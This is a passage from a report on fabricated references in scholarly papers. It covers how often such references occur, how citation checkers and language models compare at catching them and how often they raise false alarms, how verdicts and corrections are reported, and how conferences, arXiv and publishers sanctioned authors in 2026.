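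Among the linked references, the program found 1,278 whose authors seemed to disagree with the record. A manual check removed 450 of them because the program had made a false match. Those references cited blog posts, news articles or papers from other publishers with titles similar to that of an ACM publication. The researchers then classified the remaining 828:

| Explanation for the disagreement | References |
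|---|---|
| The ACM's data were wrong, but the published PDF was correct | 229 |
| Authors added, omitted, reordered or possibly invented | 225 |
| An acceptable variation in the reference | 188 |
| A committee or working-group report, which people cite in many ways | 150 |
| A typo or similar human error | 22 |
| An unusual substitute for "et al.", such as "and al" | 14 |

The most common explanation was therefore a fault in the data the program used to check the references. Missing authors were by far the most frequent error in the second group, and many of those references could simply have been written carelessly.

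To look for fabrications, the researchers combined these 225 references with 239 others. The second set came from references that appeared to cite computing-education venues, but that the program had not linked to the ACM's library and Semantic Scholar could not match by title. The researchers searched for all 464 by hand and identified 30 as fabricated, in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. Thirteen matched no publication. The other 17 had real titles, but some or all of the authors were invented. Seven of those 17 listed at least one correct author.

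One of the 17 attributes "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" to three prominent researchers who did not write it. The title, conference and DOI are all correct, so only the author names could reveal the error. Comparing authors works well here because the program can find the right record from the real title. The same approach did so badly on İlter's chimeras because most of them had altered titles.

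The studies were also likely to find different kinds of fabrication. Denny and colleagues searched specifically for correct titles with wrong authors, so their 17 in 30 is not a reliable estimate of how common that combination is. İlter's first pass accepted any reference whose title matched and compared authors only for those still in doubt, so it would have accepted the reference to "Programming Is Hard" despite the wrong names. İlter's rate of 0.14% may therefore be too low, although some auditors would classify a real title with invented authors as a metadata error rather than a fabrication.

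### Safeguards and their costs

Each kind of failure needs a different safeguard, and most of them create some new errors or extra work:

| Problem | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Similar titles on different papers | Require words such as "not", numbers and technical terms to agree, however short they are | A typo in one of these words causes a missed match |
| Shortened or changed titles | Compare parts of titles, and search by author and year as well | More false matches, especially on short, general titles |
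| Different forms of a name | Allow for initials, alternative spellings and "et al." | An invented author with the right surname passes |
| Damaged text | Read the source file, and report anything unreadable as "not checked" | Many papers have no available source file, so more references remain unchecked |
| Chimeric references | Compare authors in both directions, and have a person read the doubtful ones | More disagreements to review, most of them innocent |

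Source files are the most effective remedy for extraction errors, but they aren't always available. Zhao and colleagues could take references directly from the source bibliography for 60.9% of the arXiv papers in their audit, and had to use PDFs for the rest. If the reference list is numbered, a checker that has only a PDF can at least compare the number of references it extracted with the last number in the list, which would reveal the worst omissions with very little extra work.

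Neralla and colleagues suggest an author veto, which would stop a reference from passing on its title alone if the authors are wrong or missing. Going by the published scores, a rule that required at least half of the cited authors to match would have stopped four of the six fabrications their tool accepted. The other two, with author scores of 75 and 100, would still have passed. The researchers tested no genuine references, so they don't know how many the veto would wrongly stop. In İlter's results, only four of the 67 references that combined a familiar title with different authors were fabricated, and at least 44 were real works. An author veto should therefore send a reference for review without declaring it fabricated.

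Manual review is slow. Xu and colleagues had 16 research assistants check 2,530 references that their program had flagged because it found no sufficiently similar title. The assistants checked each reference at least twice, which took about a month. They confirmed 1,301 as valid and found that another 490 cited websites, code repositories and other non-academic sources.

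## How often checkers err and what a flag is worth

A flag is more likely to be correct when fabrications are common. If a fifth of the references are invented, even a careless checker's flags will often be correct, but if only one in a thousand is, most of a good checker's flags will be on sound references. Judging a checker therefore requires some idea of the base rate, the share of all references that are fabricated. The two largest audits found very different rates.

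### How many references are fabricated

Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv and bioRxiv; SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science, law and the humanities; and a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Counting only the rise in unmatched titles since late 2022, they estimated a rate of 0.27% in PubMed Central and 0.39% on arXiv in August 2025.

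The May 2026 *Lancet* audit by Topaz and colleagues also covers PubMed Central. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023. The proportion rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The audit found 4,046 fabrications among 97.1 million checked references, or about one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues' rate for the same archive is one in 370.

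Part of the gap arises because the *Lancet* total goes back to 2023, when fabrications were rare. CIDRAP reports a rate of 51.3 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, which seems to count fabricated references rather than affected papers. At about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013% of references, still only a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' rate.

The definitions don't explain the rest of the difference, since both audits required that the title match nothing in several large databases, including Google Scholar. A more likely reason is that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with an identifier, which left out 23% of the total. Publishers often add PubMed numbers with software that looks up each cited paper, and that software would find no number for an invented one, so most fabrications could be among the references left out. About 1.1% of those would have to be fabricated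 to account for the whole difference, which is possible, but neither audit tested it. An experiment by Linardon and colleagues provides some evidence against this explanation. GPT-4o attached a DOI to 33 of its 35 fabrications, so a reference copied from a chatbot may well have an identifier.

Topaz and colleagues also tried to avoid false alarms. When a reference did not match the record for its identifier, their program applied several filters before classifying it as fabricated. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the researchers used AI to separate fabrications from formatting differences such as shortened titles. They estimate that 91% of the references they counted as fabricated were. But as Practical Neurology notes, their validation could not show how many fabrications they had missed.

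Zhao and colleagues' rate would be too high if people have begun to cite more unlisted material, but the researchers consider it a lower bound. They also found more unmatched titles in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. This suggests language models cause much of the excess, but it doesn't show how large the true number is.

The base rate varies even more with the source of the references:

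| References | Share fabricated | Audit or experiment |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central papers, end of 2025, references with an identifier | 0.013% | Topaz and colleagues |
| Survey papers about language models | 0.14% | İlter |
| bioRxiv preprints, August 2025 | 0.21% | Zhao and colleagues |
| PubMed Central papers, August 2025 | 0.27% | Zhao and colleagues |
| arXiv preprints, August 2025 | 0.39% | Zhao and colleagues |
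| SSRN working papers, August 2025 | 1.91% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, August 2025 | 2.2% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Literature reviews written by GPT-4o | 19.9% | Linardon and colleagues |

A checker may encounter fabricated references more than 50 times as often in a model's raw output as in preprints, presumably because preprint authors remove many fabrications and find many references without a model.

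Of the 2,810 affected papers in the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 had only one or two fabricated references, so a checker usually has to find one bad reference in an otherwise sound list. There are exceptions, such as a 2025 paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 checked references were invented.

### A benchmark for checkers

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests citation checkers on 2,526 BibTeX references, of which 1,036 are sound and 1,490 are bad. Nearly all the sound ones cite papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Most of the bad ones are real references that a program altered. Language models wrote others, and 108 came from documented cases.

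The bad references cover 14 types of error. Some are easy to catch, such as a DOI that doesn't resolve or a paper by "John Doe and Jane Smith". Others combine a real title with another paper's authors, change one word of a title ("Attention Is All You Want"), or describe a realistic paper that doesn't exist.

The table shows some of the results on the main set of 1,119 references. The language model judged each reference from memory unless the table lists a lookup or a tool.

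| Checker | Bad references caught | Sound references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| bibtex-updater, a rule-based tool | 82.0% | 5.1% |
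| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

Detection rates are misleading without false-positive rates. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught almost the same share of bad references, but DeepSeek flagged more than four times as many sound ones. Small models were worse still. Some flagged more than 95% of all references, so they caught nearly all the bad ones, but their flags didn't help distinguish bad references from sound ones.

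False-alarm rates can change from one run to another and with the wording of the prompt. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of the sound references. In September, with the same prompt and settings, it flagged 15.4%, apparently because something had changed in the service that ran the model. On a sample of 150 references, a shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate from 58.0% to 21.2%. The ranking of the models hardly changed with the wording, so it is more reliable than any single rate.

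### Why lookups can raise false alarms

Two models raised more false alarms when they had access to databases, even though lookups can find papers a model doesn't remember. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 47.8% when it could make up to five lookups per reference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12.7% of sound references in the May tests, and 43.1% when it could call bibtex-updater.

Kim and colleagues attribute the increase to the way the models combined the answers. They tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned nothing, even if another database had it. To test this explanation, the researchers took the models out of the process and had a fixed program search Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for each title:

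| Rule | Bad references caught | Sound references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if most databases lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The strictest rule removes most of the false alarms but misses three quarters of the bad references, because many of them have a real title and a mistake in another field. A field check can catch these mistakes. bibtex-updater adds a field check to roughly the same rule, so it catches far more bad references than the title search does, at almost the same false-alarm rate.

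Lookups did much less harm on references that ChatGPT had written. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater on 341 of these, covering 42 topics, which other researchers had checked by hand. It caught 97.5% of the fabricated references and flagged only 4.5% of the sound ones. The second figure may be low because the real works a chatbot cites tend to be well known, so the databases are more likely to list them.

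### Recent papers look fabricated

A model that judges references from memory has trouble with papers published after its training data ends. Kim and colleagues added 300 sound references from 2024 and 2025 and found that most models flagged far more of them than of the older ones:

| Model | Sound references flagged, 2021–2023 | Sound references flagged, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 7.3% |
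| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 76.3% |

The two Claude models may have seen more of these papers in training. But in a separate test, Opus 4.7 accepted 84% of the recent papers whose authors it could not name, which suggests that it doesn't treat every unfamiliar paper as fabricated.

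Checkers raise more false alarms on the newest references. The benchmark includes 35 genuine arXiv preprints from February 2026, and 15 of the 18 checkers with detailed results wrongly flagged all of them. In 89% of false alarms on biomedical references from 2026, the models gave the date as the reason, for example by saying that 2026 is in the future.

Telling models to answer "uncertain" about papers that might be too new helps some of them. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to judge about half of the recent references but only 9% of the older ones, and its false-alarm rate on the recent ones it did judge fell from 18.6% to 9.7%. GPT-5.1 stopped flagging sound recent references, but only because it declined to judge 94% of the recent set. It also declined to judge 53% of the older set.

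### The two-stage cascade

The best result in the benchmark came from using a language model only for the cases that fixed rules couldn't settle. bibtex-updater decided 882 of the 1,119 references and passed the other 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could make up to five lookups for each. Sonnet classified 151 as bad and two as sound, and left 84 undecided. When the undecided ones were counted as bad, the combination caught 99.0% of the bad references and flagged 3.7% of the sound ones. On a second set of 831 references, it caught the same share of bad references but flagged 5.8% of the sound ones.

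The same researchers built the benchmark and bibtex-updater at the same time, with the same kinds of error in mind. They therefore leave the tool and the cascade out of their ranking and treat both results as an upper limit.

Kim and colleagues' choice of sound references also favours the cascade, because they accepted a reference as sound only if at least two databases listed the title. A reference in this benchmark that the databases can't confirm is therefore almost certainly bad, so counting undecided references as bad causes almost no errors. In real reference lists, the same rule can wrongly flag many real works. İlter found that real works missing from every queried index outnumbered fabrications.

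The cascade did worse outside machine learning. For 152 sound biomedical references from 2021 to 2023, bibtex-updater alone returned no verdict for 71%. With Sonnet added, the cascade returned a verdict for all of them but wrongly flagged 18.9%, about five times the rate in the main test. The researchers had already replaced the details of these references with clean Crossref records, so untidy formatting did not cause the extra flags.

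### Tests on references from real papers

*CiteAudit* includes a set of references from real papers, with 467 false ones and 2,889 sound ones, as well as a larger set with false references made by altering real ones. Comparing the two shows how much a clean test can hide:

| Checker | False references caught, real papers | Sound references flagged, real papers | Sound references flagged, generated set |
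|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's own system | 444 (95.1%) | 149 (5.2%) | 136 (3.8%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 351 (75.2%) | 412 (14.3%) | 511 (14.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 349 (74.7%) | 756 (26.2%) | 3,364 (93.8%) |
| GPTZero, a commercial checker | 338 (72.4%) | 1,358 (47.0%) | 623 (17.4%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 366 (78.4%) | 1,379 (47.7%) | 0 (0%) |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 sound references in the generated set, but almost half of the sound ones from real papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on the real papers than on the generated set. The paper still argues that the generated set is a faithful substitute, because GPTZero caught 72.4% of the false references in both. That comparison leaves out the sound references, where GPTZero's false-alarm rate went from 17% to 47%. The results on real papers are therefore the ones to use when choosing a checker.

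The paper's own system did best by a wide margin. It searches the web, then scholarly sources if necessary, and a language model compares the evidence with the reference. But its developers also built the test and used a similar web search to help label the references, so the system might do less well on an independent test.

Badalova and Mayr had no tool of their own to promote. They ran five free checkers on three documents with 104 references, of which 33 had a problem and 71 were sound:

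| Tool | Problems caught, out of 33 | Sound references flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

HalRef flagged a slightly larger share of the sound references than of the bad ones, so in this test a flag from it didn't make a reference more likely to be bad. Even the most cautious tool, HalluCiteChecker, flagged more than a quarter of the sound references. It searches only the ACL Anthology (a collection of papers on language technology), arXiv and DBLP, so it can't confirm most work outside computer science.

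The sample is too small to rank the tools with confidence, especially as 26 of the 33 problems were in one document. But most of these tools had to extract the references from a PDF first, a step the larger benchmark leaves out because Kim and colleagues gave each checker a reference already divided into fields. Some of the false alarms are extraction errors, which a journal that screens PDFs would also get.

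### The precision of a flag

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the precision of a checker's flags from the base rate and the checker's two error rates. Suppose a checker reads N references, of which a share b is fabricated. It flags a share d of the fabricated references and a share f of the sound ones.

```
fabricated references flagged:   N × b × d
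sound references flagged:        N × (1 − b) × f

precision = b × d / ( b × d + (1 − b) × f )
```

The number of references, N, cancels out, so precision is the same for a short list as for a large collection. Precision does depend on the proportion of references that are sound. When sound references vastly outnumber fabricated ones, wrongly flagging even a small share of the sound ones can produce more false flags than there are fabrications.

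Kim and colleagues use the example of a large conference with 10,000 submissions of 50 references each, or 500,000 references, and assume that 2% of them are bad. That looks high if "bad" means fabricated. GPTZero found 100 fabricated references in the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, which is about 0.04% at 50 references per paper, although it may have missed many. Kim and colleagues also report that the rate they measured in real submissions was indistinguishable from zero. A rate of 0.4%, close to arXiv's, seems a better guess for submissions.

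The next table applies both rates to a checker that catches 95% of fabrications and flags 5% of sound references. The best system performed about this well on the real papers in *CiteAudit*.

| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Sound references | 490,000 | 498,000 |
| Fabricated references flagged | 9,500 | 1,900 |
| Sound references flagged | 24,500 | 24,900 |
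| All flags | 34,000 | 26,800 |
| Precision of a flag | 27.9% | 7.1% |

At the lower rate, 13 of every 14 flags are wrong. The number of false alarms hardly changes between the two columns, because almost all the references are sound in both. Someone would also have to check 26,800 flags by hand, more than ten times as many as Xu and colleagues' assistants checked in a month.

The same checker would do well on raw model output. If 20% of the references were fabricated, as in GPT-4o's literature reviews, 83% of its flags would be right. At the 0.013% fabrication rate implied by the *Lancet* audit, about one flag in 400 would be right.

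Writing the formula in terms of odds makes it easier to compare checkers:

```
odds that a flag is right = b / (1 − b) × d / f
```

The checker affects the result only through d / f, the ratio of its detection rate to its false-alarm rate. For half the flags to be right, this ratio has to be 49 at a base rate of 2% and 249 at a base rate of 0.4%. On the generated references in *CiteAudit*, GPT-5.2 exceeded both figures because it flagged no sound references at all, but on the real papers its ratio was only 1.6. None of the results in this table reaches even 49:

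| Checker and test | d / f | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, main benchmark set | 26.8 | 35.3% | 9.7% |
| System from *CiteAudit*, real papers | 18.4 | 27.3% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, main benchmark set | 9.5 | 16.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, main benchmark set | 5.9 | 10.7% | 2.3% |
| DOI lookup only, main benchmark set | 5.1 | 9.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.1, main benchmark set | 2.0 | 4.0% | 0.8% |
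| RefChecker, three documents | 1.9 | 3.8% | 0.8% |

The DOI lookup has a lower false-alarm rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but also lower precision, because it catches so few bad references. Since the rows come from different tests, small differences between them mean little. The calculation also assumes that a checker catches fabricated references as often as it catches the bad references in its test, which included many metadata errors.

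The *Lancet* audit shows that high precision is possible at a very low base rate. If 91% of the 4,046 references it flagged as fabricated really are, about 360 flags are mistakes. That is one false alarm per 270,000 references, thousands of times fewer than any checker in the table would produce. The filters made this possible, but they probably discarded many real fabrications too. Missing some is acceptable in an audit meant to give a cautious minimum, but a journal trying to stop every fabricated reference would need a different balance between misses and false alarms.

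### Flags on flawless papers

A 5% false-alarm rate sounds low, and it is about the share of existing records that Crossref's best matcher missed on real reference strings. But a paper has many references, and each is another chance for a mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance that a flawless paper with 50 references gets through without a flag is 0.95 multiplied by itself 50 times:

```
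chance of no flags:            0.95^50 = 0.077
chance of at least one flag:   1 − 0.077 = 0.923
```

About 92% of flawless papers would therefore get at least one flag, and flawless papers would average 2.5 flags each, so an editor couldn't treat a flagged paper as unusual. To flag only 1% of flawless papers, the checker would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02%, or one sound reference in 5,000.

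In practice the errors aren't independent, because whatever makes one reference hard to confirm often affects others in the same list. Kim and colleagues found that 18 checkers flagged, on average, 44% of the sound references to papers from ICML, a major machine-learning conference, but only 9% of those from CVPR, the main computer-vision conference. All the CVPR references had DOIs, and none of the ICML ones did.

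When false alarms cluster in certain papers, fewer papers are flagged, but those papers get more flags each. Suppose the false-alarm rate is zero for half of all papers and 10% for the other half. The average is still 5%, but now only about 50% of flawless papers get a flag, and those in the second half get five on average. These papers are likely to cite very recent work or fields that the registries cover badly. Several flags in one paper are therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than they seem. A journal should measure a checker's false-alarm rate on its own kind of paper before using it.

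### What counts as fabricated

In four of the benchmark's 14 error types, the cited work exists, but the reference names the wrong conference, presents a preprint as a conference paper, leaves out some of the authors, or gives a preprint the wrong venue and year. These types make up 139 of the 519 bad references in the second set. Whether a checker should flag them depends on what the user wants to find.

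The published rates imply these counts for that set:

| References | Flagged by the cascade | Flagged by bibtex-updater alone |
|---|---|---|
| 380 with the other ten types of error | 376 | 352 |
| 139 to real works with the four types above | 138 | 83 |
| 312 sound references | 18 | 25 |

A copy editor wants to find every error, so the cascade is clearly better. A conference looking only for invented papers would count flags in the middle row as false accusations. By that standard, the cascade wrongly flagged 156 of 451 references to real works (35%), and bibtex-updater wrongly flagged 108 (24%). Kim and colleagues scored 20 checkers and variants both ways. Sixteen ranked differently under the conference's standard, which put bibtex-updater first instead of the cascade.

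Even this division favors the checkers. Several of the other ten types, which Kim and colleagues describe as covering works that don't exist, change only one detail of a real reference, such as the DOI or the year. These would not be fabrications under Zhao and colleagues' rule either, because it considers only the title.

Conferences don't agree on what counts as a hallucinated reference. ICML's 2026 instructions count a reference as hallucinated only if no document has a similar title, and specifically exclude a wrong venue or a swapped list of authors. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, also counted real works with "egregiously incorrect" details. ACL, the main conference on language technology, made hallucinated references grounds for rejection without defining them. The same flag could therefore lead to rejection at one conference and a request for a correction at another.

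The definition of an error changes the base rate as well as the error rates. CIDRAP quotes Topaz and colleagues as saying that about one in four references in medical journals contains some error. If every such error counted, the base rate would be 25%, and the checker that catches 95% and wrongly flags 5% would have a precision of 86%. Among 500,000 references it would raise 137,500 flags. But if 2,000 of the references were to papers that don't exist, at most 2,000 of those flags, or about 1.5%, could point to an invented paper. The 86% is therefore the chance that a flagged reference contains some error, not the chance that the paper was invented.

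## Reporting a verdict and acting on it

At the fabrication rates in published papers, most flags are wrong, so a checker should give the person who reviews a flag enough information to settle it quickly. Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026), in *CITEANCHOR*, describe a reference to "Atom3D: Tasks on molecules in three dimensions", a real paper with 13 authors. The reference lists ten authors, seven of whom did not write it. A useful report might look like this (the last two lines are made up):

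```
agrees:          title
conflicts:       authors (7 of the 10 cited are not among the record's 13)
compatible:      year (2020 preprint, cited as a 2021 conference paper)
record:          Townshend, Vögele, ..., Dror, arXiv, 2020
not in record:   conference
lookups:         arXiv and Crossref finished; DBLP timed out
```

The report has to distinguish "not in record" from "conflicts", because a record that names no conference can't show that the cited conference is wrong. Including the record lets the reader compare the author lists in under a minute and notice if the program matched the wrong paper. If the program found no record, the reader needs the nearest candidate and a list of the searches that finished.

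### Twelve codes instead of yes or no

Many checkers reduce all this to "real" or "fake". CiteTracer, the checker by Li and colleagues, gives one of 12 codes, along with the fields in question and the sources it used:

| Verdict | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Real | R1 | Everything matches |
| | R2 | Harmless formatting difference, such as an abbreviated venue |
| | R3 | "Et al." replaces some authors |
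| Potential | P1 | Nickname or alternative spelling of an author's name |
| | P2 | Blog post, code repository or other non-academic source |
| | P3 | Minor detail, such as the publisher, that no source records |
| Hallucinated | H1 to H5 | Wrong title, authors, venue, year or identifier |
| | H6 | Minor detail that a source contradicts |

The middle group is the main improvement. If a reference gives page numbers but no database lists any for that work, a yes-or-no checker still has to accept or reject the reference, whereas CiteTracer can assign P3 and leave the decision to a person. It would assign H6 only if a record gave different page numbers.

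This distinction is difficult for language models. In a test on altered references, GPT-5.5 put only 78 of 271 ambiguous references in the middle group and called 174 hallucinated. CiteTracer, which uses a separate language-model judge for each of the three verdicts, classified all 271 correctly. With a single general judge instead, its F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) for the middle group fell from 95.8 to 20.8. Even with all three judges, CiteTracer called 3.3% of the sound references hallucinated when it read BibTeX files and 6.8% when it read PDFs.

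The codes show an author what to correct, but they are less useful to someone deciding whether to reject a paper, because none of them specifically means that the cited work does not exist. H1 covers both an invented title and a real title with one word changed, and a reference with the wrong year also counts as "hallucinated". Several codes together are a better sign of invention. On real cases, the references that CiteTracer correctly flagged had an average of 2.24 kinds of error.

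Those real cases include 807 references from 647 papers that ICLR rejected. CiteTracer labeled 796 of them hallucinated and the other 11 potential. This is limited evidence of its accuracy, because an automated checker had already flagged references in those papers, and the set contains no sound references, so it can't show how often CiteTracer raises false alarms. Li and colleagues advise verifying every flag by hand before an editorial decision and not treating an error as evidence of intent.

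### Finding the work the author meant

CiteAnchor, the system by Tong and colleagues, decides separately whether a citation is wrong and which real work, if any, the author meant. The Atom3D reference is wrong, but its title identifies the intended paper. Another reference in the study cites "A survey on efficient deployment of large language models" as arXiv:2307.03744. That number belongs to a paper comparing ways to search the web, and no bibliographic record has the cited title.

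To test the second decision, the researchers tried to trace each false citation in the real-paper set from *CiteAudit* by hand. After they removed unsuitable entries, 423 remained. They traced 252 to a single work and found no unique source for the other 171. Two annotators, working separately, agreed on 415 of the 423. Of the 252 traceable citations, 185 (73%) had only the authors wrong, and another 33 had both the title and the authors wrong.

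A working identifier did not mean that the cited source existed. Of the 39 untraceable citations with an arXiv number, 35 had a number that led to a paper, but none of those papers had the cited title.

CiteAnchor first decides whether the citation is to a paper, a book or a web resource, which determines where it searches. It checks stored records and identifiers, then services such as Crossref, and uses a general search engine only if these produce no plausible match. It then marks each field as a match, a conflict or missing. Because merged databases often have incomplete author lists, it counts an extra cited author as a conflict only if two independent records omit that person. Fixed rules settled 80% of the citations. A language model judged each of the rest three times, and the majority verdict was used.

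If the citation is wrong, the program groups the records that describe the same work and looks for a work that the evidence supports. If it finds none, it searches once more. It proposes a correction only if exactly one work fits.

The researchers tested detection on the full *CiteAudit* set, including its sound references. They ran CiteAnchor and the *CiteAudit* system with the same two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and OpenResearcher-30B, an open model that can run on a conference's own computers:

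| System and model | False references caught | Sound references flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CiteAudit*, Gemini 3 Flash (published result) | 444 (95.1%) | 149 (5.2%) | 0.838 |
| *CiteAudit*, GPT-5.6 Luna | 361 (77.3%) | 120 (4.2%) | 0.762 |
| CiteAnchor, GPT-5.6 Luna | 378 (80.9%) | 54 (1.9%) | 0.841 |
| *CiteAudit*, OpenResearcher-30B | 222 (47.5%) | 379 (13.1%) | 0.416 |
| CiteAnchor, OpenResearcher-30B | 384 (82.2%) | 128 (4.4%) | 0.784 |

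CiteAnchor's best F1 score is almost the same as the published one for *CiteAudit*, but it wrongly flags about a third as many sound references and misses almost four times as many false ones. This makes it better suited to a conference that rejects papers over false references, though if 0.4% of references were false, only about 15% of its flags would be right.

For the second decision, the researchers compared CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna working from memory and with the same model using web search:

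| | From memory | Web search | CiteAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable citations for which it proposed a source | 23.0% | 85.3% | 65.9% |
| Share of those proposals that were right | 36.2% | 90.2% | 95.2% |
| Untraceable citations it flagged and left without a source | 19.3% | 31.0% | 92.4% |
| All 423 citations handled correctly | 12.8% | 58.4% | 74.7% |

Web search found more of the right works than CiteAnchor, about 194 compared with 158. CiteAnchor's lead comes entirely from the untraceable citations, where web search usually accepted the citation or supplied a source. With OpenResearcher-30B, CiteAnchor handled 70.7% of these citations correctly and web search 5.4%.

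The researchers also removed parts of CiteAnchor, using GPT-5.6 Luna, to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Detection (F1) | Citations handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.841 | 74.7% |
| One overall judgment on the same records | 0.643 | 59.3% |
| No search engines | 0.734 | 72.6% |
| No bibliographic databases | 0.773 | 53.2% |
| Same procedure for papers, books and web pages | 0.761 | 66.9% |

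Replacing the field-by-field procedure with one overall judgment hurt detection the most, even though the model saw the same records. The change also altered the instructions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of checking fields separately. The databases mattered most for finding the right work. The same people wrote the rules for labelling a citation traceable and the rules CiteAnchor follows. Both sets of rules give the title the most weight, which may favour CiteAnchor over systems that weigh the evidence differently.

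### Why a wrong correction can be worse than none

Readers can see that a reference marked "source not found" is suspect. If a program replaces it with a real paper that the author never used, readers lose that warning, and the new reference passes every existence and field check even though it may have nothing to do with the sentence that cites it. In the example of the survey on efficient deployment, a poorly written program could insert the paper on web search just because the arXiv number leads there.

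The open model with web search did this often, proposing a source for 120 of the 171 untraceable citations. It also found the right work for 129 traceable citations, but for 70 of them it copied the author list from the faulty citation, and that list was usually what needed correcting. CiteAnchor avoids the second problem by taking the author list from the record. A program should present any correction as a suggestion next to the original reference and let the citing author confirm it.

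### What conferences, arXiv and publishers did in 2026

ICLR ran a program that extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in several databases and on the web. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations for the conference and flagged 9,000, which appeared in about 1,000 manuscripts.

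In its retrospective of 31 March, ICLR (2026) acknowledges that the program had "a significant false positive rate". It would flag a paper with a non-English title, for example, if the authors had translated the title. Area chairs, who each oversee the reviews for a group of papers, therefore checked the flags, and the program chairs then checked them all again. At least three people reviewed each flagged paper. The conference rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference without a full decision on its merits (a "desk rejection"), and let the authors appeal.

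The chairs declined to say how many papers they rejected for this reason. If the 647 papers that Li and colleagues collected are nearly all of those rejected, about two thirds of the flagged papers had at least one bad reference. The share of individual flags that were correct could be much lower, since the flagged papers averaged about nine flags each.

ACL acted later in the process, checking the final versions of papers it had already accepted, when anonymity rules no longer prevented the use of an automated system. Program chairs and senior area chairs then reviewed every flagged citation. ACL rejected every paper found to cite non-existent literature, more than 100 in total, although some authors might already have made travel plans. The rejected papers have to go through the normal resubmission process. ACL's statement doesn't include the number of false alarms.

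According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1% of all accepted papers, contained fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers per paper had missed. For 2026, Tong and colleagues report that NeurIPS checked references automatically and passed the flagged ones to human reviewers. They cite only a Reddit discussion about the automatic notices, so the false-alarm rate and the consequences for authors remain unclear. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors are responsible for every reference, and hallucinated citations violate the Code of Conduct.

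arXiv suspends authors for a year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output, such as a reference to a non-existent paper. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through readers' complaints, and that the cases strain its staff and volunteer moderators. After the year, authors can ask for reinstatement, but arXiv may first require work that has passed peer review, typically three papers. It has not given a false-alarm rate.

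Naddaf and Quill report that Frontiers' tool flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, not all of which turn out to be real. Publishers differ in how they respond to fake references. Springer Nature withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may allow a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions or suggest wider misconduct. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, uses plagiarism software to find odd references and then checks them by hand. In January she rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions because of fake references, and she doesn't allow resubmission.

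### How strict should the sanction be?

The case for strictness starts with the author's responsibility. Checking that a cited paper exists takes a few minutes, and ACL considers inventing a citation and letting a model invent one equally unacceptable. In an announcement quoted by 404 Media, arXiv argues that if authors did not check a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Fortune (2026) points out that even one fabricated citation would traditionally be grounds for rejection in principle, because references are meant to show that authors have read the work they cite.

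An invented reference is better evidence of careless AI use than most other signs, because anyone can search for the cited paper. ICLR also ran software to detect AI-written text in its submissions, but nobody can look up whether a model wrote a paragraph, and ICLR passed those results only to area chairs.

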